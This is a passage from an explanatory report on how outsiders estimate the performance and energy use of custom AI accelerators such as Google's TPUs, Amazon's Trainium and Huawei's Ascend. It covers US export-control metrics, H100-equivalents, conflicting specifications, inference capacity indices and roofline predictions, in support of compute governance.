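# Estimating the capability and energy use of custom AI accelerators for compute governance

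## Custom AI chips and why outsiders need to estimate them

A custom AI accelerator is a chip that a company designs for AI calculations, usually to run in its own data centres. The best-known examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Here, the term also covers chips from a few specialist firms, such as Cerebras and Groq, whose designs differ from graphics processors. Governments and researchers want to know how much computing power these chips provide in total, how much electricity they use and what their owners do with them. The owners publish only some of this information, so outsiders have to estimate the rest.

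Most AI work still runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly Nvidia's. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. A GPU contains thousands of small programmable cores, and the same product can draw images, simulate weather or train a language model. A custom accelerator gives up some of that flexibility. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a chip that does little else can devote more of its area and power to them. The main component of a TPU, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, is a matrix multiplier laid out as a "systolic array", in which data enter once and flow through thousands of arithmetic units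 that accumulate results without going back to memory at every step.

GPUs and custom AI chips are less technically distinct than they were. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's recent GPUs as true accelerators for generative AI, with larger matrix engines than before. The commercial difference matters more to anyone trying to estimate a chip's abilities, because a laboratory can buy a GPU and test it.

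### The main families

Google has made TPUs for over a decade and runs Gemini, Search and Maps on them. Its cloud customers can rent the seventh generation, called Ironwood, and in April 2026 the company announced an eighth, with one chip for training (TPU 8t) and another mainly for inference, which means running trained models (TPU 8i). Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs Trainium, named for training, and Inferentia, named for inference. Such names are no longer a reliable guide to how the chips are used. Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that Trainium handles much of the activity on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models, which is inference work. Meta's MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, but Reuther and colleagues describe its first two generations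 as focused on inference. Microsoft built Maia for its Azure data centres, and OpenAI has developed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom.

Huawei's Ascend is the largest family of custom AI chips in China. Reuther and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC made the original Ascend 910, but that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC now makes the 910B and 910C because of American export restrictions. Cambricon, a Beijing company, sells the Siyuan series, known in English as MLU.

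The specialist firms' designs are more unusual. Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other companies cut into dozens of chips. Groq's chip keeps data in on-chip memory, and its compiler schedules every operation in advance. SambaNova makes a "reconfigurable dataflow" chip, in which software rearranges the internal connections to follow the path of data through a model.

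### Quantities and units

An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations, because the result has a million entries and each needs a thousand multiplications and nearly as many additions.

A chip's number format is the way it stores each number, mainly how many bits it uses. A billion model weights take up 2 gigabytes in a 16-bit format such as BF16 and 1 gigabyte in an 8-bit format such as FP8. Using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed. As a rough rule, Epoch AI estimates that throughput doubles each time the number of bits is halved. A speed figure therefore means little without its format. As Data Center Dynamics pointed out when Google launched Ironwood, a machine that performs 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits is more powerful than one that performs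 the same number at 8 bits.

Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip could perform in a given number format. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists Ironwood's peak as 2,307 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 4,614 trillion in FP8. At the BF16 peak, the matrix multiplication above would take just under a millionth of a second.

No real workload keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. If a training run gets 923 trillion useful operations per second from an Ironwood chip in BF16, utilisation is 40%. For training, engineers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which includes only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, not any that the software repeats.

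Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Ironwood has 192 gibibytes of memory and moves 7,380 gigabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes about 28 milliseconds. This memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SRAM is memory on the processor chip. It is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of silicon, so designers include little of it. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM and 384 megabytes of SRAM, a ratio of 750 to 1 (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

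The balance between arithmetic and memory matters because a language model works in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For a model with 70 billion weights in FP8 on a single Ironwood chip, each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 0.3 seconds of arithmetic at peak speed, while reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes less than 0.01 seconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. In decode, the chip has to read all the weights again for every new token, which takes 9.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token takes about 0.03 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that one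 read of the weights produces a token for each of them.

Chip designers have begun to build separate chips for prefill and decode. Amazon's new Trainium3SR does only decode and has no HBM, while the ordinary Trainium3 handles prefill. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* gives the SRAM bandwidth of a complete system as 41 petabytes per second, which equals the combined HBM bandwidth of more than 5,500 Ironwood chips. Amazon says its Ergo language model produces over 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 when the two kinds of chip work together. That gain would be hard to predict from a rating in operations per second.

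Power is the rate at which a chip uses electricity, in watts, and energy is the total over time. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI, and so uses about 24 kilowatt-hours in a day. Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained power that the chip's cooling can handle. Analysts often use it to estimate consumption because they have no better figure. If a chip with a TDP of 1,000 watts spends much of the day waiting for data from memory and averages 600 watts, it uses 14.4 kilowatt-hours, and an estimate based on TDP is two-thirds too high.

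### Why these chips are harder to assess than GPUs

The most obvious obstacle for outsiders is getting access to the chips. Until now Amazon has only rented out Trainium, through its cloud division AWS, and Meta keeps MTIA for itself. Jassy told analysts in October 2026 that Amazon intends to sell Trainium to other companies from late 2027, but Amazon has published no prices and no way to order. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said the same month that customers can now have TPU systems in their own data centres (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The number of such contracts is limited, and Google's parent company expects most of the revenue from them in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*. Both companies are offering complete systems to large customers, which does not help a university group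 that wants to measure the power use of a single chip.

When a company keeps the chips it designs, there are also no sales to count. Jassy's figure of $50 billion for Amazon's chip business is the yearly revenue the company would take in if it sold the chips that AWS now uses itself, according to Heute's *Amazon greift Nvidia mit eigenen KI-Chips an*.

Companies often publish only partial specifications for their custom chips. Google's table for the eighth generation gives peak throughput only in a 4-bit format (FP4), while its table for Ironwood gives only 16-bit and 8-bit figures, so comparing the two generations requires assuming a conversion. Neither table states the power of a chip. The technology site XPU.pub estimated about 1 kilowatt per Ironwood chip from Google's remark that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts. That is a sensible inference, but the estimate includes whatever else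 the 10 megawatts covers. In *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025), The Next Platform complained of having to "piece together" the chip's details, "as usual", after a briefing that covered some of them. Epoch AI often leaves columns empty in its database of more than 180 accelerators, which draws mainly on manufacturers' data sheets. The survey by Reuther and colleagues includes neither Maia nor any SambaNova chip.

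Where figures exist, they do not always agree. Google's documentation gives the older TPU v5p the same peak in FP8 as in BF16, 459 trillion operations per second. StorageReview lists 918 trillion for the same chip, in a row that combines 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers. That may explain the gap, but a reader who takes StorageReview's number as the FP8 peak would get twice Google's figure. Figures for chips still in development also change. In December 2025 AWS promised that Trainium4 would have six times the FP4 throughput of Trainium3, and a year later it raised the target to ten times.

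Renting a chip avoids some of these problems, since the customer can at least time a workload, but the result depends on software that the designer controls. An executive at an AWS partner called Trainium's software a black box that left developers confused about the chips' behaviour, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Heute. A slow result may reflect immature software more than the chip itself, and a compiler update alone may make the same chip faster a few months later. Amazon has since released some of its tools as open source. Independent testing has also improved somewhat. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 is now on InferenceX, a benchmark of inference performance. Power is harder to measure, because the customer sees only the readings that the cloud provider chooses to expose and cannot attach a meter to the rack.

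### What compute governance needs to know

Compute governance means using computing power as a means of governing how AI is developed and used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and owners and governments can exclude people from using them. A handful of companies dominate key steps of the supply chain, and compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Its authors disagree on which policies they would want, and they warn that compute governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

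Custom accelerators are the hardest case for the claim that AI compute can be measured. An owner can measure its own chips fairly easily, but verification is harder for an outsider who has never handled the chip, does not know its power draw and cannot see how many there are.

Governments and researchers have four main uses for estimates. The broadest is tracking how much compute the world has, who has it, and how fast the total grows. Sastry and colleagues propose using public information on compute to estimate what developers can build now and later, and an international registry of AI chips would make such tracking official.

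Estimates also help officials set export limits. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its rules rate chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which combines peak speed with the length of the number format. Officials setting a limit need to know which chips exceed it. They also need to know what chips China can make itself, because an export limit achieves less if Chinese chips such as Ascend and Siyuan are fast and plentiful.

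Several governments also impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train, such as 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Developers rarely publish how many operations they used, and a regulator that doubts a declaration has to estimate the number from the hardware.

The last use of these estimates is checking agreements. If states or companies promised to cap or report their compute, someone would have to compare the declared figure with an independent one. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing caps through physical limits on the networking between chips, but an inspector would still need to know what the permitted cluster could do.

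All four uses draw on the same short calculation:

operations = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

energy = number of chips × average power × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Ironwood chips for 30 days in BF16 at 40% utilisation. The run takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At 1 kilowatt per chip, it uses 7.2 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. An outsider may not know for certain any of the inputs to these calculations, all of which the developer knows.

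Outsiders need to estimate how fast each chip runs on real work, how much energy it uses, how many chips there are, and what the owner uses them for. Evidence about one of these can be good while another remains a guess. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 units in the third quarter of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled because the mix shifted to faster models. An analyst who counted the chips correctly but assumed the previous quarter's average speed per chip would have missed part of the growth in computing power.

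A chip's use is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, and it also affects how fast the chip is. A chip used to answer users' questions adds nothing to a training total, however fast it is. Growth in the world's computing capacity also differs by task. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity for running AI agents, which relies on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in plain 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

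## What published specifications show

Outsiders can usually get their first evidence about a custom accelerator from the designer's own specification, in a data sheet, cloud documentation or a conference talk. The specification normally gives peak throughput in one or more number formats, and the size and speed of the memory. Officials and researchers convert the peak throughput into a rating to compare the chip with other chips or with a legal limit.

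Engineers calculate a chip's peak performance by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each completes per clock cycle and by the clock speed. A designer can therefore revise the figure without altering the chip. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI gave the clock speed of its Jalapeño chip as 1.70 gigahertz and said it planned to reach 1.80, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That increase alone would raise the peak by about 6%.

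### Total Processing Performance

US export rules rate a chip by its Total Processing Performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, the basic step of matrix multiplication. Data sheets count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the peak in TFLOP/s (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or, for whole-number formats, in TOPS. TPP is therefore the data-sheet peak times the number of bits. The calculation adds up all the processing units on the chip, so a designer cannot lower the rating by dividing the chip into several smaller processors.

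Nvidia's H100 has an 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its 16-bit peak is half as high, but the bit length is double, so the TPP is the same. Google's Ironwood has a TPP of 36,912 in both FP8 (4,614 × 8) and BF16 (2,307 × 16). Multiplying by the bit length largely cancels the speed a chip gains from a shorter format. When formats give different results, the rule uses the highest.

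A common mistake is to use a peak figure that includes sparsity. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications when half the weights in each small group are zero. This can double peak throughput, and Nvidia's marketing often gives the doubled figure. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* lists the H100's 8-bit peak as about 2,000 TOPS without sparsity and 4,000 with it. TPP uses the lower number, as the same site explains in *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

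Press comparisons sometimes mix peak figures that include sparsity with ones that don't. The Tom's Hardware report on OpenAI's Jalapeño compares the chip's 8-bit peak of 3.4 quadrillion operations per second with 10 quadrillion for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Epoch AI puts the 8-bit throughput of the GB300, the main Blackwell Ultra product, at 2.5 times the H100's. That is roughly 5 quadrillion, so the figure of 10 quadrillion almost certainly includes sparsity. On paper, Nvidia's chip is about one and a half times as fast as OpenAI's, though the article makes it look three times as fast.

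### The export criteria

The first version of the US rule, in October 2022, covered chips that reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the link speed of two products and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register, dropped the link condition and replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs in entry 3A090 of the control list. Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph b covers those just below them.

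| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Officials added this measure because a buyer could otherwise get around a limit on TPP by buying more chips that are smaller but just as advanced, each below the limit. A small chip made on a modern process still has a high performance density.

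The measure also requires the size of the die, which an outsider may not know. Google publishes little about the physical size of its chips, and Epoch AI relies on industry analysts for die size when it estimates what a TPU costs to make.

Nvidia's products for China show how closely a manufacturer can design to a published criterion. The H20, a cut-down member of the H100's family, has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its processor is as large as the H100's, which brings its density down to 2.9, just under 3.2, so it fell outside both paragraphs. The RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded 4,800 by 10%, so Nvidia made a 4090D for China that reaches 4,707, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. The density criteria do not apply to a gaming card below 4,800 because they cover only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

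The H20 also showed that officials had left memory bandwidth out of the export limits. Nvidia had severely cut the chip's arithmetic performance but kept its memory fast. TrendForce's *Restrictions on Export of AI Chips from NVIDIA and AMD to China* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 or any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth.

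Memory bandwidth then entered the regulations themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the ordinary type of memory chip and includes HBM.) Exporters still need a licence to send any of these chips to China or Macau, although the thresholds are sometimes wrongly described as an exemption. Officials now decide these applications case by case, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. For chips above either figure, they start from a presumption of denial.

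The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, both just below the rule's limits.

Several of the conditions depend on specifications. The exporter must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and peak power, and explain any change since the product's launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm all of these figures except peak power. The total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. TPP is therefore used to measure the quantity of exports as well as to test individual chips. The general licensing instructions, in the copy published by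 CustomsMobile, also require applicants to state the aggregate TPP of their proposed exports.

Custom accelerators fit this scheme badly. Ironwood exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,912 and a memory bandwidth of 7,380 gigabytes per second. Amazon's Trainium2 would fall within the TPP limit, because Epoch AI puts its throughput at about 66% of the H100's, or a TPP of around 10,400. But the rule applies to products that were commercially available in the United States when it came out, and it caps exports at a share of US sales. Amazon had only rented Trainium2 to customers, so on a plain reading its cap would be zero.

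The bandwidth limit also has a gap because it counts only traffic between the processor and DRAM. Traffic to and from on-chip SRAM doesn't count towards the 6,500, but a chip that keeps its data there still has to meet the limit on TPP.

### H100-equivalents

The most common unit for adding up the world's computing power is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's highest rating at 8 bits or more by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Ironwood is rated at 4,614 trillion, so one Ironwood chip equals 2.33 H100e. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100e.

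If a chip runs exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, dividing its TPP by 15,832 gives its H100e, so the two measures contain the same information. This conversion does not work for chips with a different speed ratio. The TPU v5p may be one of them, since Google and StorageReview give different 8-bit peaks for it. Its TPP is 7,344 either way, because 459 × 16 and 918 × 8 are equal, but its H100e is 0.23 using Google's figures and 0.46 using StorageReview's.

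Four-bit formats cause a similar difference between ratings. Jalapeño's peak is 13.4 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits, about four times its 8-bit peak of 3.4 quadrillion. Its TPP is 53,600 based on the 4-bit peak, which the rule would use, and 27,200 based on the 8-bit peak. The chip's H100e rating, which excludes the 4-bit peak, is 1.7. The lower ratings are probably more realistic for training, since Tom's Hardware doubts that the 4-bit format is precise enough.

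### When the specifications conflict

Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is the hardest of the well-known chips to rate because three public figures give different ratings. Epoch AI, which collected the figures, uses a press report of 512 TOPS at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,096 and 0.26 H100e. Other reports give 345 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, for a TPP of 5,520. The H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so this is about 0.35 H100e. The brokerage Bernstein gave a TPP of 4,493 without the throughput behind it. That TPP implies about 281 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or 562 TOPS at 8 bits, and neither matches the other reports.

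Both figures have some support. Business Today described the chip as about 80% as fast as Nvidia's A100, which fits the 8-bit figure, since 512 TOPS is 82% of the A100's 8-bit peak of 624 TOPS. The 16-bit figure of 345 would make the Siyuan about 11% faster than the A100. But a Chinese news outlet published a photograph of a slide, apparently from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder, that shows 345. Epoch AI labels 345 "likely" in its notes, although it bases its conversion on 512.

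Both throughput figures could also be correct. The chip would then be only about one and a half times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which is unusual. Its H100e would be 0.26, the figure Epoch AI gives, but its TPP under the American definition would be 5,520, because the rule uses the highest result.

The American limit of 4,800 falls within the range of the three TPP figures for the Siyuan 590, so the published evidence does not settle whether Cambricon has reached it. The limit does not restrict what Cambricon sells in China, but it marks the level of performance that the United States has tried to keep out of the country. The Siyuan 590 has a higher TPP than the H20 by all three figures.

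Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B vary more widely, but the variation is easier to explain. The usual 16-bit figure is 320 TFLOP/s, which matches Bernstein's TPP of 5,120. Specifications for its variants range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, equivalent to a TPP between 4,480 and 6,400. Much of this range reflects real differences between versions sold under one name, so no single figure is correct for all of them, and an analyst would need to know how many of each version Huawei shipped. Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the range and gives the spread of the results.

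For the newer 910C, estimates of 16-bit throughput are much closer, at 780 to 800 TFLOP/s, but 8-bit throughput is less certain. Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure, and Epoch AI assumes that it is twice the 16-bit one. This is reasonable because the 910B's throughput doubles at 8 bits. If the 910C gained nothing at 8 bits, as Google's documentation indicates for the TPU v5p in FP8, it would be worth 0.4 H100e instead of 0.8.

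| Chip | Peak used (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | 2.33 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 at 16 bits | 12,480–12,800 | 0.79–0.81, if 8-bit is double |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 at 16 bits | 4,480–6,400 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 16-bit report | 345 at 16 bits | 5,520 | 0.35, compared at 16 bits |
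| Cambricon Siyuan 590, Bernstein | not given | 4,493 | 0.28, from TPP |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 8-bit report | 512 at 8 bits | 4,096 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 0.15 |

### What a single number leaves out

Even an undisputed rating describes only arithmetic. The H20 is rated at 0.15 H100e, but it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100. When decoding for a single user, a model with 70 gigabytes of weights therefore needs at least 17.5 milliseconds per token on an H20 and 21 on an H100. The H20 is slightly faster at this task, though it would be far slower at training or at reading a long prompt. The roofline model, a standard method of predicting performance, formalises this comparison of arithmetic with bandwidth.

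HBM bandwidth is not a useful measure of chips without HBM. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's processor, which has no HBM but moves data at 150 terabytes per second inside the chip. Its on-chip memory is small, so operators have to spread a large model over many such chips. A specification that gives memory bandwidth but not capacity can therefore make the chip look better than it is.

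Links between chips matter more as models grow too large for one processor. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis ran the DeepSeek R1 model on Nvidia's B200 in two kinds of machine. Each GPU produced 941 tokens per second in a standard eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a rack that connects 72 GPUs through fast links. Output per GPU differed by a factor of 4.4, although the chip's TPP and H100e were the same in both machines. Companies install custom accelerators in large systems of their own design, so the rating of one chip may be an even poorer guide to the performance of the whole system.

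The choice of number format can also change national comparisons. The think tank IFP estimated how much of the AI computing power made in 2026 would belong to the United States if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. For the same set of chips, the American total was 21 times the Chinese one using 8-bit throughput for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 49 times using 4-bit throughput.

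OpenAI's tests of Jalapeño suggest that the best number format for comparing chips depends on the workload. The GB300's rated throughput is about 46% higher than Jalapeño's at 8 bits and 12% higher at 4 bits. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that the GB300 led by 20 to 25% per chip package in OpenAI's own inference tests. That lead falls between the two rated leads, but Jalapeño also has nearly twice the GB300's memory bandwidth, so neither rating alone explains the result.

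### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative rating for inference, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once while running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), each request in the index's workload has a context of 262,000 tokens that the system has already processed and stored, and adds about 1,000 new ones.

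This workload puts heavy demands on memory. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in the context, known as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Each user's cache takes up memory alongside the model's weights, and the chip has to read that cache for every token it generates. When memory is full, the chip cannot serve more users, even if it has spare computing capacity.

The index expresses chip capacity in units of one GB300. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit throughput is only 2.5 times as high. According to the iXBT report, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200. These ratios make an H200 worth about three H100s on this workload, even though the two have the same processor and the same TPP. The difference comes from memory, which is 141 gigabytes on the H200 and 80 on the H100. If a chip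 had to hold 60 gigabytes of weights, an H100 would have 20 gigabytes left for users' contexts and an H200 would have 81, enough for about four times as many users.

In other published comparisons, a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of the almost identical B300 in an eight-GPU server, because the rack links more chips together. A chip from Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, while an H200 has about 0.13 times and an H100 about 0.04 times.

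Epoch AI also used the index to find that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) reached this result on 18 November by combining the index with estimates of chip sales. The comparison is between all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. The iXBT report gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6 figure, allowing for uncertainty in shipments, so errors in counting chips do not explain the gap between the two growth rates.

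Most of the gap comes from Blackwell. By mid-2026 these chips supplied about half of the world's peak throughput but 73% of its modelled capacity for agents. Ironwood accounted for another 14%, and all other chips, including all of Amazon's and Huawei's, made up about 13%. Ranking companies or countries by H100e would therefore give many older and custom chips too much weight for this kind of work. H100e remains more suitable for training, which depends more on arithmetic.

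The growth rate may not last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The move from Nvidia's previous generation to Blackwell brought an unusually large gain, and Epoch AI expects the next generation to bring a smaller one.

One reason for caution about the index is that it depends on a single workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, argues that different agent tasks need very different ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and to memory capacity. A chip could rank well for an agent with a 262,000-token context and poorly for a chatbot that answers short questions. Chips with more memory have a large advantage in the index partly because it assumes such a long context.

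The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI compared it with actual results for the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 achieved about half of the modelled throughput. The rankings and the growth rate would still hold if every chip fell short by half, but not if some fell much further short than others, which is likely for custom accelerators with less mature software. Software can make a large difference even for a GPU on general sale. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X, with no change to its specifications, served the Qwen3.5 model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers had made three changes to an open-source inference program.

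## Predicting speed without running the chip

Specifications give only the limits of a chip's speed, so an outsider must estimate how close the chip gets to them on real work. A performance predictor makes this estimate without running the workload on the chip. Chip designers use predictors to compare designs before manufacture, and cloud operators use them to choose settings for serving a model. The methods run from a one-line formula to programs that simulate a chip cycle by cycle. Errors in published tests range from about 2% to more than 400%, and most of the low figures come from tools whose developers had already timed the same chip.

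### The roofline

The roofline is an upper bound on speed. It takes two numbers from the data sheet and one from the workload:

attainable speed = min(peak throughput, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a workload does on each byte it fetches from memory. When this number is low, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed and its arithmetic units wait for data, but when it is high, the chip reaches its peak throughput. *All About Rooflines*, part of a guide for users of Google's JAX software, adds memory capacity as a limit, because a model that does not fit in memory cannot run.

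Take a model with 8 billion weights in an 8-bit format, running for a single user on one TPU v5e, an older Google chip. Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* lists a BF16 peak of 197 TFLOP/s and 16 gigabytes of memory, so the 8 gigabytes of weights fit. For each token, the chip reads every weight once and performs two operations with it, or 16 billion in all. With a memory bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second, the limits are:

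memory: 819 GB/s ÷ 8 GB per token ≈ 102 tokens per second

arithmetic: 197 TFLOP/s ÷ 16 GFLOP per token ≈ 12,300 tokens per second

The lower limit applies, so the user gets at most about 102 tokens per second. This workload performs two operations per byte, so the formula gives a maximum of only 1.6 TFLOP/s, less than 1% of the chip's peak. An analyst whose estimate of peak throughput was off by a factor of two would still make the same prediction.

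Any error in the bandwidth carries over to the predicted speed, and Google's published figure varies. The specification cited above gives 800 gigabytes per second, while another copy of the same Google Cloud page gives 800 gibibytes per second, or 859 gigabytes. The figure of 819 gigabytes per second comes from SemiAnalysis, which bases it on the speed of the memory chips. Depending on the source, the ceiling is between 100 and 107 tokens per second, a small spread compared with the other errors in this section.

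The chip gets closer to its arithmetic limit when it serves many users with each read of the weights. Dividing 197 TFLOP/s by 819 GB/s gives about 240 operations per byte, the ratio at which the arithmetic and memory bandwidth limits are equal. Each user adds two operations per byte of weights, so the chip would need about 120 users to reach that ratio. It usually runs out of memory first. If each user's KV cache took half a gigabyte, the 8 gigabytes left over after the weights would hold 16 users, and the chip would have to read all 16 gigabytes of memory for each round of tokens. JAX's *How To Scale Your Model* gives 19 milliseconds for that read. The 16 users would together get roughly 800 tokens per second, about 7% of the arithmetic limit.

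The formula also shows how ratings based on arithmetic can exaggerate the difference between two chips. Google Cloud lists the later TPU v6e with a BF16 peak of 918 TFLOP/s and memory bandwidth of 1,638 gigabytes per second. The peak is 4.7 times that of the v5e, but the bandwidth is only twice as high. For the single user in the example, the ceiling therefore doubles to about 205 tokens per second.

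A roofline holds only for the workload the analyst assumes. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so a user can get more than one token from each read of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, so the chip has less to read. An outsider unaware that an operator uses these techniques could underestimate the maximum speed.

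The real speed is more often well below the ceiling. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes rooflines, combined with small hardware tests, as a "theoretical assessment" of what a chip can achieve. More complex predictors are designed to estimate the shortfall.

### Simulating the chip's internal design

One approach is to model how data move inside the chip. Timeloop, a widely used program for this, needs three descriptions from its user. The first describes the hardware, including how many arithmetic units the chip has, how large and fast each level of memory is, and how the parts connect. The second expresses the calculation as nested loops. The third, called a mapping, specifies how the chip divides those loops among its units and in what order it runs them. Timeloop then counts the arithmetic operations and the transfers between memory levels, and calculates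 how long they take. It can also estimate energy use.

Programs like Timeloop can model only certain kinds of calculation. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMulator* that Timeloop handles regular nested loops but not programs that take different paths depending on their data. This is not a serious problem for the large matrix multiplications in a language model, because they are very regular.

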